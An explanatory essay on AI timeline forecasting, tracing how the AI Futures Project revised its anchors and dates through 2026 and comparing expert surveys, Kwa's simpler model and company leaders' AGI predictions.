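The AI Futures Project has changed the anchor for its forecasts several times since April 2025, and has published its reasons each time. Its record shows how much of a change in a forecast comes from news about AI and how much from forecasters rethinking their method. The group has also changed the milestone it puts first, so readers need to keep four of them apart:

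- A superhuman coder, the main milestone of 2025, could replace a company's coding staff even if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.
- The Automated Coder, which replaced it in December 2025, is somewhat less demanding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.
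- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The group uses it as its definition of AGI.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. They had nearly finished the story when METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, but they used the trend in the accompanying timelines forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

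The simpler of their two models started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave similar weight to a constant doubling time and to one that shrank by 10% with each doubling. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and his main co-forecaster set it at a month and a half. The table shows the time to reach the threshold in each case, assuming 167 working hours in a month and no help from AI.

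| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the code and published the most thorough critique of the forecast. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the threshold and whatever AI can do at the start. If the time horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have reached a month and a half of work only 15 months later than in the table. The forecasters allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although few inputs mattered more. The physicist also found that two different accelerating curves fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one had become infinite while the other had reached only a few months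 of work.

The critique also faulted the model's formula for AI's help with research. Run backwards, the formula implied that AI progress had sped up by about two thirds since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had guessed that AI was making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The write-up of the group's preferred model fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed their choice.

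Lifland replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, but he agreed to several corrections. By July 2025 he had moved his median for TED-AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of those corrections and partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

### A new model with later dates

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model. It still used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, but it changed how AI systems reached that amount. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's median settings gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder in the old model's accelerating version and December 2031 in the new model. The group broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

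| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Computation and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling rather than from disappointing AI progress. The largest correction was to the part of the old model that the physicist had tested by running it backwards. The old model had also assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled, as though new ideas never became harder to find.

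Lifland set his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030, and his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from 2030 to 2031. He still felt that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model over his intuitions.

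Kokotajlo was already uneasy about relying on the time horizon. With his other inputs unchanged, replacing accelerating growth with steady growth delayed the Automated Coder to 2034, and a steady doubling time of four months gave 2030. He couldn't say whether the Automated Coder would require an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. He also worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to create and to time. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, but nobody had measured it well every six months for a few years.

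### The April 2026 update

The group kept the time horizon as its anchor in its next update, but its forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028, from what Kokotajlo and colleagues now gave as late 2029. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR revised its task suite and new models stayed on the faster trend.

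Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years of work to one, which removed about 1.6 doublings. At his new rate, those doublings would take a little over six months, or less if growth accelerates. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the faster trend probably accounted for most of the change. Lifland's median moved at least as far, and the update mentions no cut to his threshold.

### Uplift takes first place

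By August 2026 the group had enough evidence on coding uplift to use it as an anchor, and the group added revenue as a third. It gave uplift the most weight because uplift's threshold was the least uncertain, although the time horizon is easier to measure.

In Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one doubles every five months, so going from 2x to 20x takes about 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the resulting date at May 2028. The next table keeps his doubling time and threshold but changes the starting value.

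| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings to 20x | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Bottom of METR's February 2026 range | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | Top of that range | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The forecast date is very sensitive to small changes in uplift near 1x. A developer would hardly notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but it changes the date by almost a year. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its own result was too low. Even so, the evidence he considered was consistent with dates more than two and a half years apart.

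He defended the fast doubling time by pointing out that exaggeration by Anthropic's staff need not distort it. If they always report twice the true gain, uplift minus one is doubled in every survey, but its growth rate is still correct. The growth rate is too high if they exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive.

In the full model, the group calculates a separate forecast from each anchor and combines them by weight. For example, the weights might be 50% for uplift, 30% for the time horizon and 20% for revenue. If the forecasts from those anchors were 60%, 40% and 70%, respectively, that an Automated Coder arrives by some date, the combined chance would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 56%. Each forecaster chose their own weights and inputs, then adjusted the result for whatever the model left out. In their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, they assumed that nobody would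 deliberately slow AI down.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than his simple calculation gives. In the full model, uplift doubles faster as AI approaches full automation of coding, and AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI.

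### Using the scenario as an indicator

The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of real events with the pace in its own scenario. If events run at 65% of the predicted pace, everything in the scenario takes about 1.5 times as long (1 ÷ 0.65). *AI 2027* placed the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computation and staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

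That was the result of the February 2026 grading. By July more data had raised the pace to about 75%, which Kokotajlo translated into an Automated Coder in mid-2027. He moved his August median one month earlier to account for this.

The grade for a single indicator can also depend on which curve the group compares it with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had put on its website, which contained an error and did not come from the model, as the physicist had pointed out. AI's speedup of software research scored worst, at 17%, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. The 17% measures the pace of progress, not the share of the predicted help that AI provided.

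A pace below 100% can still be faster than the forecasters expected. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives about two years after publication, while Lifland's median was about five years. If progress had been even, a pace of around 40% would have matched his forecast, so 65% was faster than he expected.

The method assumes that if the scenario's early chapters prove accurate, the events in its later chapters will also happen, only at a different speed. The chapters on 2025 and early 2026 mostly describe better agents, larger data centres and growing revenue, which someone could predict correctly without believing that AI would soon automate its own development. By August, some events had differed from the scenario. In the scenario, China had by then brought its AI companies together in a national project, but the group saw no sign of that in reality.

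### November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic then gave the group a measurement of the feedback it had tried to predict with its models. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speedup from the assessment. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given this result a chance of under 4%. It put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the speedup from AI had been the scenario's worst result in February.

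In the November update, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They based the new dates on several methods, none of which forecasts the Automated Coder.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
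| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software research alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

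The last method runs thousands of simulations with different inputs and discards those in which AI's speedup in November 2026 does not fit the estimate. This is a sensible way to learn which inputs are right if the model's structure is sound, but otherwise the remaining simulations may fit the estimate by accident and be a poor guide to 2027. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast dates became later, because the simulations that fitted only the November estimate usually had faster growth. The forecasters looked for the cause of their miss but reached no firm conclusion.

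The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change, so the new dates depend heavily on an estimate that METR considered rough. If Tadepalli is right that extra computation for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's contribution is closer to 1.4x and the August model was off by less.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a separate objection to the TED-AI forecast. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but many people with long timelines expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to learn work for which good data is hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. The objection does not affect the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it is a good reason to forecast TED-AI separately, using its own evidence.

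Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. In his view, forecasters should have made much of that change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress.

### Kwa's simpler model

The group's full model has 33 inputs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa observed that one of these inputs, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He built an alternative model that has eight inputs and does not use the time horizon.

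Kwa's model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so

labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles research labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share rises along an S-curve as effective compute E grows:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E₅₀ ÷ E)^v)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints of both ranges, automating 99% of tasks takes about two million times as much effective compute as AI had that month. Kwa assumed that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computation was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and reach that level in 5.7 years, in late 2031. The increase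 would take three years if 1/v is 1.5 and more than eight if 1/v is 4.2.

The full simulation adds diminishing returns, slower growth in computation after 2029 and the effect of automation on research. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa chose cautious assumptions. For instance, AI never automates the last fraction of the work in his model, which also doesn't use time horizons. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people chose to slow it. One of the AI Futures Model's builders thought he was implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model.

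His model would have missed the November result as well. With the middle values, labour uplift reaches about 2.3x by then, but Kwa gave labour an exponent of only about 0.2, so algorithmic progress is 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive value in every range speeds up algorithmic progress to about 1.8 times and overall progress to about 1.4 times, when the overall figure needed to be 1.7. Kwa's date of 2032 is probably too late if METR's estimate is right, but it is easier to defend if extra computation caused much of the acceleration.

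### Do three anchors count as three pieces of evidence?

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results first, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

How much agreement should add depends on whether the anchors could have been wrong separately. Suppose each one typically misses by s months, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

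s × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

If s is 24 months and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging cuts the typical error to 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is still about 21 months, hardly better than using one anchor.

The correlation is probably high. All three forecasts use the same model of effective compute growth, so an error in that model would shift all of them in the same direction. Anthropic supplied both the staff surveys behind the uplift trend and much of the revenue trend. One person also chose all three thresholds, and he had no past cases to check them against. The group acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

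In the August forecasts, the forecaster seems to have mattered more than the anchor. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same answer, but his final median and Lifland's were more than two years apart, even though both men had the same methods and data. Agreement among one person's methods therefore shows mainly that his beliefs are consistent, which is useful but weaker than outside confirmation.

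Kwa's model is not a fully independent check either, because he took its structure from the AI Futures Model and many of its values from other timelines models and from asking around. The methods in the November table overlap even more, since most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. A better test would be to give each anchor to a different forecaster, who would choose the threshold and growth rate without seeing the others' dates. Agreement among those forecasts would be much harder to explain by a shared guess.

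## What surveyed experts and company leaders rely on

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecast dates from hundreds or thousands of people who each choose their own method, so the result doesn't depend on one person's inputs. But the surveys rarely include questions about how respondents reached their dates, so a forecaster who starts from a survey's median is mostly relying on the survey's track record. Company leaders also give dates with little explanation, but they see unreleased models and can spend billions of dollars trying to build the AI they forecast.

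### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts runs the best-known series of expert surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent in 2016 to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey that repeated the questions with a much larger sample, and compares the results with those of a 2022 survey.

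| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent paired three years with three probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement, so the reported dates depend partly on how the researchers processed the answers.

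Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the forecast dates for the two are always more than sixty years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people in the occupations group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In 2016, respondents from Europe, Asia and North America all put the automation of AI researchers at least 80 years away, although respondents as a whole put machines that can do every task, including AI research, only 45 years away.

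The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey weights them equally. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the survey's forecast between 2022 and 2023, but that drop was still substantial, because even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey implied.

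ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys and seem to have changed researchers' general expectations much more than their forecasts for particular tasks. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

Expertise explained little of the disagreement between respondents. In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted how soon a respondent expected machines that can do every task, but where they had studied did. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74 years.

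### Milestones that came early and late

Some of the surveys' shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple, readable Python programs by about 2024 and a good high-school history essay by 2026, and GPT-4 could do both in 2023. They expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, but in late 2023 researchers still thought this was some way off. The dates they gave for AI driving a truck (2027) and working in retail (2031) have not yet arrived.

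The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, around 2050, and to prove theorems fit for top journals around 2060. By 2023 they had moved the second date up to about 2045. That year they also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI's agents solved the one on the equations of fluid flow. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected this milestone even later, around 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

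AI researchers' knowledge doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a specialist can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. The 2016 survey also took only about 12 minutes, which left respondents little time to think about dozens of dates.

### Asking the same experts again

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to track how the same people change their minds. It recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained many of their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

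The panel's newest AGI forecast, from its spring 2026 survey, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

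These medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' combined answers imply that they consider AGI more likely than not by about 2057. The question also asks when a majority of panellists will agree that AGI has been achieved, which could be some time after the first system qualifies.

The panel's short-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR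 published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while that survey was still open.

Experts on the panel had also given a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so 15 months after the panel began. This fits a pattern in which progress on tests and mathematics was faster than experts expected, although a single early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

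*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, said the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The institute corrected this after a reader pointed out that it misdescribed the experts' answers.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Sceptics say that people have always predicted human-level AI in about twenty years, soon enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 95 dated predictions made from the 1950s onwards. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

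They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting AI because they get no feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts that AI will arrive in 2050 may never find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight, which they can't. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power has to show that AI needs only steady work.

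The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. Only 15 predictions had dates that had passed by 2012, so only those could have failed, and most were from before the late 1980s. One of the researchers also had to convert each statement into a single year, even when the original gave a range or described something short of human-level AI.

Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the latest surveys reflect real learning or the same habit of placing AI about twenty years away. Habit alone would have kept the wait at about twenty years, but the wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, from 2012 and 2013, which also placed even a less demanding kind of AI about 30 years away, between 2040 and 2050. However, the panel's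 date of 2050 is again 24 years after its survey, so the wait may have stopped shrinking.

Surveying the same people again would show whether experts have changed their views better than comparing different samples. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included a small group who had also taken part in 2016. Their date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

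### Hanson's question about the last 20 years

Robin Hanson thought experts would do better if they described the past. From 2012 he asked researchers with about 20 years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If progress is steady,

years left = years so far ÷ fraction covered − years so far

At a constant pace, a subfield that covered 10% of the distance to human level in 20 years needs another 180 years, and one that covered 5% needs another 380. In Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, most answers were 10% or less. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Aaron Dollar said under 1% for robotic grasping. A few respondents said their subfield had passed human level long before.

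AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same formula to the answers Hanson collected and to a similar question in the 2016 survey. The estimated wait for HLAI depended heavily on how long respondents had worked in their subfield.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's researchers | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
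| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Newer researchers may overestimate the progress they have seen, or progress may have sped up, so that veterans' averages include many slow years. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said their subfield was accelerating, but the formula assumes a constant pace. If a subfield covered 10% of the distance in 20 years while its pace doubled every five years, and the doubling continued, it would need only another 16 years to cover the rest, rather than the 180 the formula gives.

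The answers are also imprecise. Claire Cardie told Hanson in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in 20 years, which implies it would get there in 2093. Three years later Henry Kautz put the figure at 10%, which implies 2196, though he had noticed acceleration in the previous five years. Language models have since made both dates look far too late. Experts asked about past progress can draw on what they have observed, but they still have to guess how far away human level is.

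### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic made the most specific forecast, telling the US government in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He said it could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

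Anthropic gave few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt reconstructed them in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025). He took the central assumption to be that AI would speed up engineering at AI companies, which would then speed up AI research. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to fit Anthropic's date.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do at an AI company |
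|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes a day's engineering task |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes a two-week task |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Usually completes a task of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Automates AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

Actual progress has fallen well behind the last column. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks. METR's November 2026 figure was about a working week, which halves to two and a half days. The speedup is harder to judge, because estimates in the second half of 2026 ranged from Kokotajlo's 2x to the 12x in Anthropic's staff polls.

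Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true and proposed calling it false if AI clearly lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. The forecast also looks less extreme than it did in 2025, because Lifland and colleagues now give TED-AI, a comparable milestone, roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. If they are right, Anthropic may have been wrong by only a year or so.

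In one of his shorter-term forecasts, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, though the evidence was somewhat complicated. Greenblatt also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, since Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of the code they added. Amodei also said AI "may" be writing essentially all code by about March 2026, which is too hedged to grade in the same way.

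### Hassabis and Altman

As of October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a longer forecast for him, of five to ten years. He described the change in his forecast as "updating nearer and nearer", but the reported remarks include no calculation to support it.

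His definition is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have read the answer, so success would be strong evidence that it could make a major discovery. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might fail for lack of data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model. The test also measures only one ability, so a system could pass it and still be poor at many others.

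In September 2026, Sam Altman's OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It based this target on its plans and its own measurements of how much research AI can do. OpenAI itself also judged that it had reached its earlier goal of a research "intern", though a month later its agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. By contrast, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 19 years, until 2042, to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper.

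Altman's best-known short-term forecast was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that checks its verdicts with two AI models, marks it as missed. The forecast was more premature than wrong, since by September 2026 OpenAI's research staff were running agents for more hours than they worked themselves.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Leaders know things that survey respondents don't. They see models months before the public does, know how much computing power their companies have ordered, and can watch their own staff use AI. Anthropic, for instance, reported faster progress in its research before METR confirmed it.

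Company leaders also have an incentive to forecast short timelines, because a company that seems close to AGI can more easily raise money, hire researchers and attract customers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". However, alarming forecasts can also invite regulation, which gives leaders some reason to avoid them.

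Selection may explain company leaders' early forecasts as much as salesmanship does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, so a leader's forecast can be sincere and still not represent what most experts think. Shane Legg, for example, gave a mean date of 2028 before he co-founded DeepMind. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of Armstrong and Sotala's data, found that people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

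Company leaders seem to predict AI progress too early, but by less than their critics think. Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader who expected leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. The results in AI Forecast Ledger look worse, with four misses among five settled forecasts, three of them by Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. But the ledger selects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss.

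Todd's rule is difficult to apply to AGI. If leaders are late by up to a year whatever they predict, Anthropic's prediction of early 2027 becomes early 2028 at the latest. If everything takes up to three times as long as they say, the date could slip to the end of 2030. Near-term predictions about products and test scores can't show which is right, because a leader can be well informed about next year's model and still misjudge how many more improvements AGI needs.

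### What Cotra would watch now

Outsiders could rely less on leaders' claims if companies published more of what those leaders see. This is one reason Ajeya Cotra has changed the indicators she recommends. Her 2020 forecast relied on training computation, but by 2026 she was asking how much AI raises productivity inside AI companies and how many decisions those companies let it make.

Cotra's 2020 model was meant to give a date for transformative AI, perhaps decades ahead, while her new indicators are meant to warn that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In Mogensen and Stockton's summary, she says "the ultimate real-world measure is actually just observed productivity". She would like companies to run randomised trials when they introduce AI tools to their own staff.

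Cotra also wants to know how much high-level authority AI has in practice, because productivity could rise while people still made every important choice. An early measure is the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. A company that lets AI choose which experiments to run, or how to divide its computing power, has given it much more authority. These decisions are closer to the event she wants to forecast than a brain's FLOP count is, and tracking them doesn't require a theory of how AI resembles biology.

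The drawback of the change is that outsiders can't collect the data themselves. Cotra considered having a third party combine the companies' figures into an anonymous average, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably guess which figures came from which company. She was also sceptical of confidential reports to a government agency, because a small staff might not interpret them quickly enough or persuade others to act. She prefers publication, since researchers are still working out which measures matter.

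Cotra still expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote work by the early 2030s. Her new indicators have too short a record for her to extrapolate that date from them, and they have no obvious threshold.
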